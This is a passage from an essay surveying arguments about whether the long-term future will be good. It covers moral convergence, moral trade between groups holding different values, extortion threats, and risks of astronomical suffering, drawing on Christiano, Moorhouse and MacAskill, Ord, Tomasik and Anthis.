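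Selfish people might reach a good future without aiming at it if a future's value is the total wellbeing in it and good experiences seem good to whoever has them. They would then tend to discover the same superb experiences and want more of them. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best experiences might be so alien that nobody could have them and remain the same person, much as a bat couldn't learn what being human is like without ceasing to be a bat. A selfish person has no reason to produce bliss that only somebody else can feel. People might stop caring about personal identity after enough reflection, but then their motives would no longer be selfish in any ordinary sense.

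### Goods that serve almost any goal

Whatever people want, they will probably need knowledge and engineering to get it. If either is good in itself, any ambitious civilisation will produce some value without aiming to. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) says he knows several people who think productive beings are morally valuable simply for being productive. He finds it hard to sympathise with them, but if they're right, a galaxy full of productive beings would be good whatever they produced.

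But people who want something only as a means stop pursuing it once they have enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare someone who wants to own as many books as possible with someone who wants books only to become well read. The collector will end up with far more books, including many she never opens. Knowledge is especially unlikely to fill galaxies, because a civilisation needs to make each discovery only once and can then send copies everywhere. The most valuable thing might also serve no other purpose, and some useful things might be bad in themselves.

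People seem more likely to reach the good without aiming at it if the good is preference-satisfaction, since everyone tries to satisfy their own preferences. But if a larger number of satisfied beings makes a future better, much of the possible value would come from creating them, and someone who owns a trillion spare star systems could satisfy their own preferences without doing so.

### Does cruelty disappear as technology improves?

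Ben West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, suggests that laziness could do the work. He used to expect a bad future, largely because of factory farming. Americans, about 320 million of them, were killing some ten billion farmed land animals a year for food, and technology had made the animals' lives worse. Chickens once had to go outdoors to avoid vitamin D deficiency, until synthetic vitamins let farmers keep them inside and antibiotics let farmers pack them closely. A fellow effective altruist changed his mind over lunch in 2014, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

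1. People are mostly lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering only when it saves them trouble.
2. The most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering, so better technology will lead people away from it.
3. People will also go to a little trouble to reduce suffering, and technology reduces the trouble required.
4. The future will therefore contain less net suffering, and will be good.

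Trucks have replaced mules, and meat grown without a conscious animal could replace factory farms. Enslaved people harvest cocoa because nobody has built a machine that does it as well. Some shoppers pay extra for slave-free chocolate, but West knows of no group that pays extra for cruelty.

Readers doubted the second step. The easiest way to fill a realistic fantasy game might be to simulate conscious characters. Hurting digital minds might be the easiest way to motivate them, and learning itself might require suffering. Someone who loves nature could, with the best intentions, spread wild animals and their suffering to other planets. A commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* objects that many people would refuse the efficient substitute as "weird", and that AI might strengthen this attachment to tradition.

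Another reader thought West had the order of events backwards. The reader thought that people who already cared about farmed animals started the work on cultured meat, and that changing moral views did more than industry to end American slavery. If that's right, these improvements depended on people who were trying to do good.

Even if laziness does remove cruelty, it gives nobody a reason to go further and make the future good. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, replied to West that solutions which remove suffering by removing consciousness also remove happiness. A robot that picks cocoa replaces a slave's misery with no experience at all. That would be an enormous improvement, but it only brings a bad future up to about 0, the value of extinction.

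### Christiano's two pictures

Christiano had contrasted two reasons for optimism four years earlier. One is that people whose lives matter morally want the best for themselves, bargain with each other, and create a world that is good to live in. The other is that some people are altruistic and use their influence to create such a world. Someone who relies on self-interest will mostly want markets and governments to keep working well, while someone who relies on altruists will care more about what future people value and how much power the altruists among them have.

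Christiano thinks altruists would supply most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. By altruistic standards, they should do at least as well as any other group, since they could always copy a group that did better. He suspects they'd do many times better, because selfish people have little reason to create large populations or to make sure that new minds enjoy their lives. He concludes that the goodness of a world depends mostly on how much explicit effort goes into making it good. Stein-Perlman made a similar claim twelve years later.

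Under the formula for sharing out value, a group with 1% of the resources supplies more than half the value only if everyone else's resources are, on average, at most about a hundredth as productive as the group's. Christiano describes his case for a productivity gap as mostly vague hand-waving, so his estimate is a thoughtful person's opinion rather than independent evidence.

### What very rich people would buy

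He also expects altruists to have much more than 1%. One reason to agree with him is that people's selfish wants may run out before their moral ones do. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first, whereas for a person who cares about strangers, helping the thousandth may matter about as much as helping the first. Forethought's essay represents such a person with the utility function

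*U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*,

where *x* is spending on oneself, *y* is spending on altruism, and *f* rises ever more slowly.

Suppose *f*(*x*) is 1,000,000 × ln *x*, with both kinds of spending measured in dollars. An extra dollar spent on oneself then adds 1,000,000/*x* to utility, and an extra dollar given away adds 1. Someone with $100,000 gets ten times as much utility from spending a dollar on themselves as from giving it away, so they give nothing. At $1 million the two are equal, and every dollar beyond that goes to altruism.

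| Total to spend | Spent on oneself | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 0% |
| $1 million | $1 million | 0% |
| $10 million | $1 million | 90% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | 99.9% |
| $100 billion | $1 million | 99.999% |

If this person were a hundred times more selfish, the threshold would rise to $100 million, but with $100 billion they would still give away 99.9%. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who decide how society goes to be millions or even billions of times richer than today's, so even a faint preference for the good could lead them to spend almost everything on it.

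However, the calculation also applies to any other want that doesn't run out. Some people might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more copies of themselves, or want to collect as many galaxies as they can. Suppose a galaxy collector gets 1.01 units of utility from a dollar spent on galaxies and 1 from a dollar given away. They will spend everything above the threshold on galaxies and give nothing, although they care about the good almost as much. Competition for status has a similar effect. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of wanting to be the richest person alive. Whoever becomes the richest has satisfied that want, but if many people have it, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

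Some of these wants would be more wasteful than others. On a hedonistic view, filling a galaxy with blissful copies of oneself would create a great deal of value, while merely owning a galaxy would create none.

Moral wants can also be fully satisfied. Someone who thinks that a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can get will have no moral use for more resources once they have created one. Moral wants without limit can still be mistaken, like those of the temple-builders who would carry on after learning of something better. The argument from wealth is good evidence that the largest share of the galaxies will go to wants that grow in proportion to resources, but not that those wants will be for the good.

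Today's billionaires ought to be a test case. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at about $16 trillion, so a real return of 5% would bring in $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away perhaps $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. The $50 billion is a rough inference: people with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth.

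In the 6% figure, all the money that billionaires reinvest is counted as selfish spending, though some of them may mean to give it away later. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that giving makes up between 20% and 50% of what billionaires actually spend. That share is much higher, but still far below the 99.9% in the table. So the figures are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, but not much evidence of how people who owned a trillion star systems would behave.

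### Do patient values win?

Altruists could also come to control more resources because they are willing to wait. Like Shulman's Eudaimonians, they can gather resources first and spend them on good lives later. Christiano argues that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness as such. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and people who care how a country looks in a century will use their political influence for that instead of for victories today.

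He has to explain why history doesn't look like this. Part of his answer is that animals, including humans, rarely plan far ahead, so evolution had to give them short-term drives that lead to reproduction. People also can't pass on their values reliably. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation that grows by hiring will slowly drift towards the values of the people available to hire. If people could build machines that plan well and keep their goals, both obstacles would disappear.

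To see how long this could take, suppose patient people own 1% of the world's wealth and grow it by 3% a year while everyone else manages 2%. The patient would own half of all wealth after about 470 years and 99% after about 940, which is consistent with Christiano's figure of a thousand years. But after 50 years they would own only 1.6%. If people divide up space or fix their institutions permanently this century, patience will have had little effect on who owns what by then.

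Patient people also don't necessarily aim at the good. If nine in ten of them are saving to build temples and the rest are altruists, selection for patience will enrich both groups at the same rate, and nine-tenths of the patient wealth will still go to temples in a thousand years. Moorhouse and MacAskill also raise the possibility that discounting the future is correct, in which case selection for patience would favour a moral mistake.

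Christiano is less worried because he thinks people's long-term wishes resemble their stated moral views and would grow more alike on reflection. If people bargain successfully, he expects a future based on everyone's long-term interests to be perhaps ten times worse, by his own values, than one based on those values, and probably not a thousand times worse. He admits he is generalising mostly from academics and intellectuals. A future ten times worse would still fall well short of mostly great by his standards.

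A commenter also objected to Christiano that people would have to build machines with stable values before much more evolution took place, and that such machines might be too inefficient to survive against rivals whose values drifted. Christiano put the chance that people would handle the transition above 50% but below 90%. He conceded that he hadn't addressed how values could change while machine intelligence was taking over.

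### How far does present agreement go?

Wealth and patience would both do more good if people agreed on what to aim at. Some expect such agreement almost regardless of how history goes. On this view, which *Beyond Existential Risk* compares to a planet's gravity, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would be drawn the rest of the way to the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and do it.

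They call the hoped-for outcome "WAM-convergence", meaning convergence on a view of what is good that is widespread (most people with power share the view), accurate (the view is right) and motivational (they act on it). People already widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful on almost any view of what matters, so the agreement may not survive once everyone has plenty of them and has to choose between, say, happiness machines and lives of striving.

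Moorhouse and MacAskill model moral reflection as a random walk. If two people start with the same views and reflect independently, their views will, on average, be ten times as far apart after a hundred times as much reflection. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so the present closeness of their views is weak evidence that they would stay close. However, the model assumes that reflection doesn't tend to move people toward the truth, so someone who expects good arguments to bring people together will reject it.

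If reflection caused past moral progress, that progress would be evidence that people are drawn towards the good. But Moorhouse and MacAskill offer other explanations. Liberal societies may have happened to win the wars and have the industrial revolution. Or liberal values may suit an economy that depends on educated workers, and could lose that advantage once machines do the work. People also conform under pressure. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. And we judge the past by the values we have inherited, so the trend was bound to look like progress.

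Their strongest point is that the victims of slavery and the subjection of women could help correct those errors by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't, though people kill some 200 million of them a day. Many of the mistakes that could waste a galaxy would also leave nobody to protest.

### Better advice

The best case for convergence is that advanced AI could give people help with moral reasoning that nobody has had yet. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do it at all. If human brains are that badly suited to philosophy, centuries of moral disagreement are weak evidence about what better minds would conclude. Much of the disagreement is also about facts, or comes from mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise if shown them, and AI could correct both. Moorhouse and MacAskill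 imagine each person running billions of simulations in which they reflect for millions of years from different starting points.

Learning the facts might matter a great deal. A civilisation that mistreats digital minds because it wrongly believes they feel nothing could stop once it knew better. But people choose what to ask their advisers. Politicians, for example, appoint advisers who share their outlook, then ask how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask you to imagine buying your partner a birthday present while suspecting that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you'd see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. Most people would buy the present anyway. Explaining the arguments to them might not help much, because a conclusion that takes a wiser mind millions of years to reach could mean as little to us as online privacy would have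 meant to a Sumerian priest.

### If moral truths don't depend on us

Whether reflection leads people to the same conclusions also depends on what morality is. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that both of the main answers raise problems.

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If so, people who reason well have something to converge on. But the truth may not be close to what they already want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most people to find it weird, even alien. Externalists about moral judgement think people can sincerely believe that something is right and not care, as when someone accepts that they ought to give to charity and doesn't. Internalists think moral beliefs always motivate at least a little, but that gives people a reason to avoid acquiring such beliefs. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests they could do this by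 irrevocably committing their resources to their present purposes, or by making sure they never hear the arguments.

This may be too pessimistic about internalism, because a weak motive could be enough. If everyone came to believe the same moral truth and felt even slightly moved by it, the argument from wealth would apply to all of them, and they would use their surplus for what is actually good. An owner of a trillion star systems could give up 99% of them and still have ten billion. But the collector's problem remains, since anyone with a slightly stronger want that also never runs out would put everything toward that instead. Realism and great wealth together therefore give more hope of convergence than either does alone, but not enough to make it likely.

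### If they do

Antirealists deny that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes. One such view is subjectivism. In its simplest version, to call one outcome better than another is just to prefer it. People's preferences differ, partly because most people care far more about whether they starve than about whether others do. In a more sophisticated version, the better outcome is the one you would prefer after ideal reflection. This narrows the gap between morality and motivation, but different people may still prefer different outcomes after such reflection.

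In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, two people who have both become classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences have the most of it, and which physical structures produce those experiences most efficiently. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that satisfying a thirst, listening to music and knowing that your child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If no fact settles which of the vast number of possible experiences is best, two people choosing independently would almost certainly choose different ones. They could also disagree about how to reflect, for instance how much weight to give simplicity relative to intuition, or how far to move from their present values.

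An antirealist could reply that reflection has a natural target, because everyone is drawn to some states and recoils from others. But people value sad films and exhausting exercise, and addicts crave things they don't value, so attraction is an unreliable guide to what anyone would endorse. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that other readers said they would still want people like themselves to get what they want, even after reflection. They compare this confidence to a six-year-old's certainty that he and a classmate will be best friends forever.

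How much value would be lost to disagreement depends on how far the best use of resources exceeds the alternatives, which is unsettled. If many kinds of experience are nearly as good as the best, two people with slightly different ideas of bliss could both be satisfied with either version. Some people may need no convergence at all. After ideal reflection, someone might be content as long as their friends and family lived well and the rest of the future wasn't terrible. They could get nearly everything they wanted even if nobody else shared their view.

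### Experiences that reveal their own value

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a theory, "meta-ethical hedonism", on which reflection would lead people to the same view of what is good, whatever their starting points. It says that goodness is a property of conscious experience which we encounter directly, and that encountering it inclines us to believe that the experience is good. With pain, for example, it's hard to picture someone in agony who doesn't think they are in pain, or someone who thinks they are in agony when they aren't. If we recognise value in the same way, a human, an alien and an artificial mind could all learn what is good by having good experiences, however different they were to begin with.

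This would also supply the counterpart to natural selection that self-interest lacked. People who could redesign their own minds would try something new, notice that it was better, and keep going. They could still get stuck, as evolution does, if every small change made things worse and the best experiences required large ones. They'd also have to be willing to try states that looked unattractive from outside. And even after discovering how good an experience was and wanting it for themselves, they would still need a reason to want it for strangers in another galaxy.

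Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in the theory and think it helps show which kinds of convergence are plausible, but they don't think anyone should be confident in it. They expect either broad convergence among many kinds of mind or almost none, whereas many people expect humans to end up agreeing with each other but not with aliens or AIs. Their reason is that if the target is very narrow, shared human nature is too vague to lead everyone to it. Something in the arguments or the experiences themselves would have to do so, and that should work on other minds as well.

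Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a person would achieve little by seeking as much power as possible, even if there would be almost no convergence on the good. Each person might then seem to have a reason to seek power, since nobody else would use the galaxies as they wished. But in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, someone who multiplied a billionth of the world's power a hundredfold would raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be worth if that person controlled everything. If many kinds of mind would converge, the future is worth much more to begin with, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think a lifetime's work on survival or on better futures could improve it by more than that.

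## Could a minority who aim at the good secure most of the value?

The future may contain both people who optimise for goodness and people who don't. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a universe in which groups with different values each hold territory roughly in proportion to the power they had when settlement began. Individuals could also split their resources between luxuries, a mistaken ideal and the real good. Such a universe could have anywhere from almost none to all of the possible value, depending on what share of its resources goes to the best use.

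On a linear view, if ordinary uses of galaxies are worth very little next to the best one, optimisers with 5% of the galaxies would supply nearly all the value that existed, but the future would be worth only about 5% of the maximum. If they had 70% of the galaxies, it would be worth about 70%. To do better, a minority must obtain more galaxies or persuade other people to use theirs differently, and it might do either by trading.

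### Trade between people who disagree about morality

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals and gives about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty, doesn't think animals matter morally, and eats meat because it's convenient. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty as long as he gives up meat. Neither changes the other's mind, but Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for poor people is well worth a small sacrifice, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

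Even opponents can trade. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the donations would largely cancel out, both agree to support Oxfam instead. The deal can still make sense if they disagree somewhat about whose campaign is more effective. If each thinks a dollar does twice as much for their own side as for the other, each sees the two donations as a net gain of $500 for their cause. Oxfam would receive $2,000, so they should still agree if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

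A moral trade is guaranteed to improve the world only by the standards of the people who make it. Ord acknowledges that it could make things worse by other people's standards, or by the correct standard if nobody holds it, though he thinks this is unlikely overall.

He considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Inspections and penalties help with cheating, but contract law can't establish what somebody would have done without the deal. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible and good deals very easy to find. Such contracts would deal with cheating, but the AI would help with the second problem only if it could predict what people would have done without the deal.

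### One galaxy for the majority

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people think a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have every other galaxy.

Suppose the utilitarians are 1% of the population and everyone starts with an equal share of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Without a deal, the utilitarians have 200 million galaxies and get about 1% of the value they think possible. The majority have 19.8 billion and need at most one. After the deal, the utilitarians have all but one galaxy, almost a hundred times their original share, and the majority have given up nothing they care about. If the utilitarians were only one in a million, the smallest minority Moorhouse and MacAskill consider, their share would grow almost a millionfold.

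In return, the utilitarians would give up their claim to 1% of the Milky Way. They could also promise not to build anything the majority find abhorrent. That promise might matter more, because people who are content with one galaxy may still object to what happens in the others.

*Stratified Utopia* describes the same kind of arrangement, in which nearby resources go to "mundane" values, such as raising children or protecting sacred sites, and distant ones go to "exotic" values that grow with scale. It argues that markets, negotiation and even war could all lead there, because the supporters of each kind of value would give up most for the places they wanted most. But it puts the likelihood of something like this at only about 5%. Both groups would need comparable influence when people divided up space, they would have to keep wanting different places, and the division would have to last.

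Competition for status could threaten the arrangement, since people who want to outrank their neighbours may want distant galaxies too. According to the essay, status depends more on price than on quantity, and distant stars would be cheap. People today don't show off their wealth by the total weight of their possessions. That's a fair reply unless many people want distant stars for other reasons, in which case the stars won't be cheap.

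### When both sides want everything

Two groups with linear views both want every galaxy, so neither can hand one over without a loss. They could still trade if they differ about when they want resources, or about the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Otherwise they have to find a "hybrid good", a single use of resources that serves both views. For example, hedonists who want bliss and objective-list theorists who mainly want wisdom could agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

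Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that the gains from hybrid goods are fairly limited. If two groups each own a galaxy, even a hybrid that was perfect on both views would only double what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly the best on a hundred views.

However, the twofold limit assumes that the groups start with equal shares, and a small minority could gain much more. Suppose the minority controls a share *s* of resources, and each side thinks the other's favourite use is worthless. Let a side's own favourite use be worth 1 per unit, and let the hybrid be worth *h* to the minority and *k* to the majority. If a share *y* of all resources goes to the hybrid and the rest to the majority's favourite, the majority gets

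1 − (1 − *k*) × *y*.

Without a deal, the majority would get 1 − *s*, so a deal leaves them no worse off as long as *y* is at most *s*/(1 − *k*). The minority can then get up to *h* × *s*/(1 − *k*), or *h* if everything goes to the hybrid. They do better than they would without a deal only if *h* + *k* is more than 1.

| Worth of the hybrid on each view | Most that a 5% minority could get |
|---|---|
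| 0.5 | 5% (no gain) |
| 0.6 | 7.5% |
| 0.75 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 95% |

These are upper limits, because the majority would gain nothing. But they show that a minority could get most of what it wants if a nearly perfect hybrid exists, and almost nothing extra if the best hybrid is mediocre.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that good hybrids exist when the best use on each view is highly particular. A mind that spends some of its energy on wisdom probably doesn't produce the most bliss per joule. They also think that the vast majority of experiences yield less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones, and a hybrid worth less than half on both views helps neither side. So the large gap between the best uses and the rest, which makes deliberate optimisation important, also makes compromise harder. If the best use of a star is a thousand times better than nearly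 anything else, a use designed partly for another purpose will probably be one of the far worse ones. If the gap is small, hybrids are easier to find, but the minority also needs them less.

Similar views don't necessarily make trade easier. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, and they agree that nobody can worship both at once. Claudia mostly cares about the environment, so Annie and Bob probably each have more to gain from a deal with her than from a deal with each other.

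### How many of the rivals would be altruists?

If the correct view is linear and good hybrids don't exist, its supporters can still get galaxies by trading with people who want few, but they will compete with everyone else whose wants are linear. How much they get depends on how many of those competitors there are.

Few people now care about what happens across billions of galaxies, and an unusually large proportion of those who do are altruists. But as people become very wealthy, many others may have only linear wants left to satisfy, including the wish to collect galaxies, and AI-assisted reflection may lead more people to linear views. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer what they call a rough guess that, when the bargaining happens, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences of any kind as in the whole population. They don't derive the factor of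 ten from any data.

If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of the people competing for distant galaxies. If everyone had equal wealth, they might get about 1% of those galaxies, which is ten times their share of the population but still a very small part of the possible value. To get half, they would have to be about one in twenty of the whole population. They would also have to agree on what is best and be right about it.

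### Goods that everyone wants a little

Forethought's paper on moral public goods describes a kind of trade that works well for linear preferences. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each would most like to fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves, and nobody cares about anyone else's copies. They all also value what the paper calls "consensium", which might be civilisations of happy people, but only a thousandth as much as copies of themselves.

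Without an agreement, they all make copies of themselves. If they agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy of copies, which they value at 1,000, and gets a million galaxies of consensium, which they value at 1 each. By everyone's standards, the result is a thousand times better. A switch like this benefits everyone whenever the number of people taking part is larger than the factor by which they prefer their private projects to consensium.

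If this works, a future in which nobody is devoted to the good could still be excellent, as long as nearly everybody cares about the good slightly. But each person would do better if everyone else switched and they didn't. Forethought models a contract that takes effect if 90% of people sign. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.1% as much as their private projects, the contract succeeds about 99% of the time. If they value it only 0.001% as much, the contract succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though success would bring every signatory $900 worth of benefit for each dollar they paid. People might also alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute to it.

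Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people and spend the money on what they vote for. This depends on people being willing to give more when each dollar does more good. Today they seem to give away a fairly fixed share of their income regardless of how much good it does, and if that continued, coordination would change nothing.

The shared good may also not be the best one. People might agree to leave most of space as a nature reserve, or to create happy humans when other minds could be far happier. They might also cooperate in smaller groups. If a billion nationalists value their nation's benefit a hundred times as much as consensium, each gets more from a deal with the other nationalists than from a deal with all ten billion people on Earth. Moral public goods therefore reduce the need for an altruistic minority only if what most people weakly want is close to what is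 best.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. An ordinary trade benefits both sides, but here Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

A few carried-out threats could cancel a great deal of good. If a unit of resources spent on bads does a hundred times as much harm as a unit spent on goods does good, then spending 1% of resources on carrying out threats outweighs everything achieved with the other 99%. Harm could outweigh good this heavily because suffering matters more than happiness, or because some bads take far fewer resources to produce than the goods needed to make up for them. It could also do so on a bounded view that limits the total value of goods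 but not the total disvalue of bads.

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who make them. According to Forethought, groups that cooperate on a shared good could become easier targets, because an extortionist can threaten them all with something they all dislike.

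Laws against threats would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would accept such laws or that the laws would last. They admit they haven't studied the subject closely. There is little public writing on it, partly because discussing threats may make them more likely, so outsiders can't easily check how serious the problem is.

### Who holds power, and when they bargain

Moral trade requires at least one participant with the right values. Suppose 1% of people would come to hold the correct view, and rulers are chosen at random. A single ruler has a 1% chance of holding the view. The chance that at least one ruler holds it is about 10% with ten rulers, 63% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a thousand.

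If the rulers never traded and value were linear, these cases would all be equally good on average. A 1% chance that one person uses everything well is worth as much as a certainty that people use 1% of everything well. Spreading power improves the average only if the minority can then buy more from others, or persuade them. (Real rulers aren't a random sample, of course, and the people who seize absolute power may be much less likely than most to care about the good.)

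Shared goods complicate the case for spreading power. Forethought finds that if people's private wants are gradually satisfied, a dictator may spend more on shared goods than a group that can't coordinate, because one person's wants are satisfied sooner than a group's. In most of its models, a group that can coordinate does better than either. A dictator might also trade acausally with distant civilisations, treating their own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will choose. This would work only if the dictator accepts a disputed theory of rational choice.

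Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even where power is widely spread, a majority could forbid what a minority values most. If voters found hedonium repulsive, they could ban it in every galaxy, including those they had no wish to use. Voting can also go wrong because people vote to show loyalty to a group. The risk of such bans complicates the proposal to fund shared goods through taxes, since a government able to collect taxes across galaxies could also enforce bans there.

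The outcome also depends on when people bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss Nash bargaining, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the sides' gains compared with having no deal. People who still lack security and comfort might gladly trade their claims on distant galaxies for them. Once they are rich, only their linear wants are left to satisfy, and they might give up a galaxy only in exchange for another.

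An early bargain would therefore favour the minority, but people would have to sign away nearly the whole universe before they had thought about what they wanted from it. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that it is troubling to give one value system 99% of the stars and call the division fair. People who later regretted the deal might try to undo it.

### Which moral views come out well

Moorhouse and MacAskill combine these considerations with the different views about how value grows. The table below shows whether they think compromise would lead to a mostly-great future in each case. The middle column covers the case where people devote a small but meaningful fraction of resources to carrying out threats.

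| If the correct view is ... | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Capped, subtracting bads from goods before applying the cap | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but with bads weighing much more than goods | Unlikely | Likely |
| Capped, with goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and probably worth nothing or less | Likely |
| Linear | Unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
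| Linear, with bads weighing much more than goods | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

The verdict of "likely" for views that count goods and bads separately seems too hopeful. On those views, a tiny proportion of bads can ruin a huge civilisation, and threats are only one source of bads. People might also mistreat digital servants for convenience. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority who care about digital minds could pay others to treat them well, if this took few resources. But on these views, the minority would have to get nearly every owner in every galaxy to treat digital minds well, including any who enjoyed cruelty and refused payment.

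Compromise works best for views that need few resources and can tolerate some bad things elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore recommend giving such views a small share of the universe, since this takes little from everyone else. A linear view does well only if many of the people with linear wants support it, or if its ideal fits unusually well with what others are already building.

MacAskill thinks that trade among people who partly agree is the most likely way for the future to come close to the best. In an earlier book, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. After considering convergence and trade, he now guesses 5–10%. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, his summary of the argument, he says that the prospect of trade raises the figure comfortably above 1%, but only if one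 sets aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. He calls this a big caveat.

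## Could an unoptimised or wrongly optimised future be worse than none?

The risk of enormous suffering, which MacAskill's guess of 5–10% leaves out, could make the expected value of the future negative. In the formula *f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*, the value-efficiency of resources that nobody optimises, *r*, has so far been a small positive number. If *r* is instead −0.01, because those resources produce slightly more misery than happiness, people who aim at the good need about 1% of all resources to bring the total to zero. With less than that, the future would be worse than empty galaxies.

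### Suffering as a by-product

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), an essay he kept revising until 2019, Brian Tomasik puts the chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. The main causes he names don't require anyone to be cruel:

- Settlers may spread wild animals, either by making planets habitable or by sending out capsules that start life there. Most wild animals die painfully soon after birth.
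- Scientists may simulate evolution on many kinds of planet, and AIs at war may simulate battles in such detail that the simulated fighters feel them.
- Useful parts of larger programs, such as those that learn from reward and punishment, may work enough like the pain systems in our brains to suffer. Tomasik calls these "suffering subroutines", and their owners may run them in huge numbers because they are profitable.

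He also thinks something nobody has yet imagined could turn out to matter more than any of these.

Settlers might relieve suffering too. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help animals on other planets. Tomasik points out that nobody has found such animals, that they might not feel pain, and that environmentalists might want to leave them alone. But he would expect settlement to increase suffering even if every reachable planet had miserable animals and the settlers were determined to help them. A civilisation that captured all of a star's light could run vastly more minds than there were animals on its planets. If it ran a million times as many, there would be more suffering than before if more than one in a million of those minds suffered as badly as the animals had.

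The 70% figure covers only total suffering and ignores happiness, so a galaxy of a trillion joyful people would count as an increase even if only one of them felt mild pain. The figure may therefore seem low. One of Tomasik's main reasons for doubt is that aliens might settle the same galaxies if we don't. Suppose that settlement is worth −0.5 if humane people control it and −1 if aliens do. Suppose also that humane people have only a 50% chance of keeping control, and that losing it would be as bad as alien settlement. Settlement from Earth is then worth −0.75 on average, so it is better than staying at home only if the chance of aliens coming later is above 75%. Tomasik finds a chance that high hard to defend.

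### Risks to population and risks to quality

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Reese Anthis (2022) counts happiness as well as suffering and is still pessimistic. Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to animals and digital minds. He measures the future's value by adding up how good or bad existence is for each individual at each moment. He calls threats to the number of individuals "population risks", the most extreme being extinction, and threats to how well they live "quality risks". If the average life is bad, a larger population makes the total worse.

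Many of his arguments come in opposed pairs:

| Reasons for hope | Reasons for fear |
|---|---|
| Violence, poverty and disease have declined. | Humans have treated each other and animals terribly, and progress has helped only a narrow range of beings. |
| People mostly want good things, and technology helps them get what they want. | People also want power, status and revenge, and may create suffering minds for war games or experiments. |
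| Evolution can favour altruism. | Evolution seems to have given wild animals more suffering than happiness. |
| Beings who can suffer may usually have the power to protect themselves. | The most numerous minds may be small, strange and powerless. |

The last pair may matter most, because the hopeful arguments from trade and cooperation apply mainly to beings who have something to offer. Factory farming supports both sides. It fits West's view that people are lazy rather than evil, but it also shows how much suffering lazy people will cause.

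Anthis scored each argument in a spreadsheet and combined the scores in several ways, using other people's estimates as well as his own. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how the total varies with the method and with whose estimates are used, so they don't imply a 70% chance of a bad future or confirm Tomasik's figure. Anthis warns that his arguments overlap, making it easy to double-count evidence, and advises strong scepticism about all such estimates.

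### Why indifference is likelier than malice

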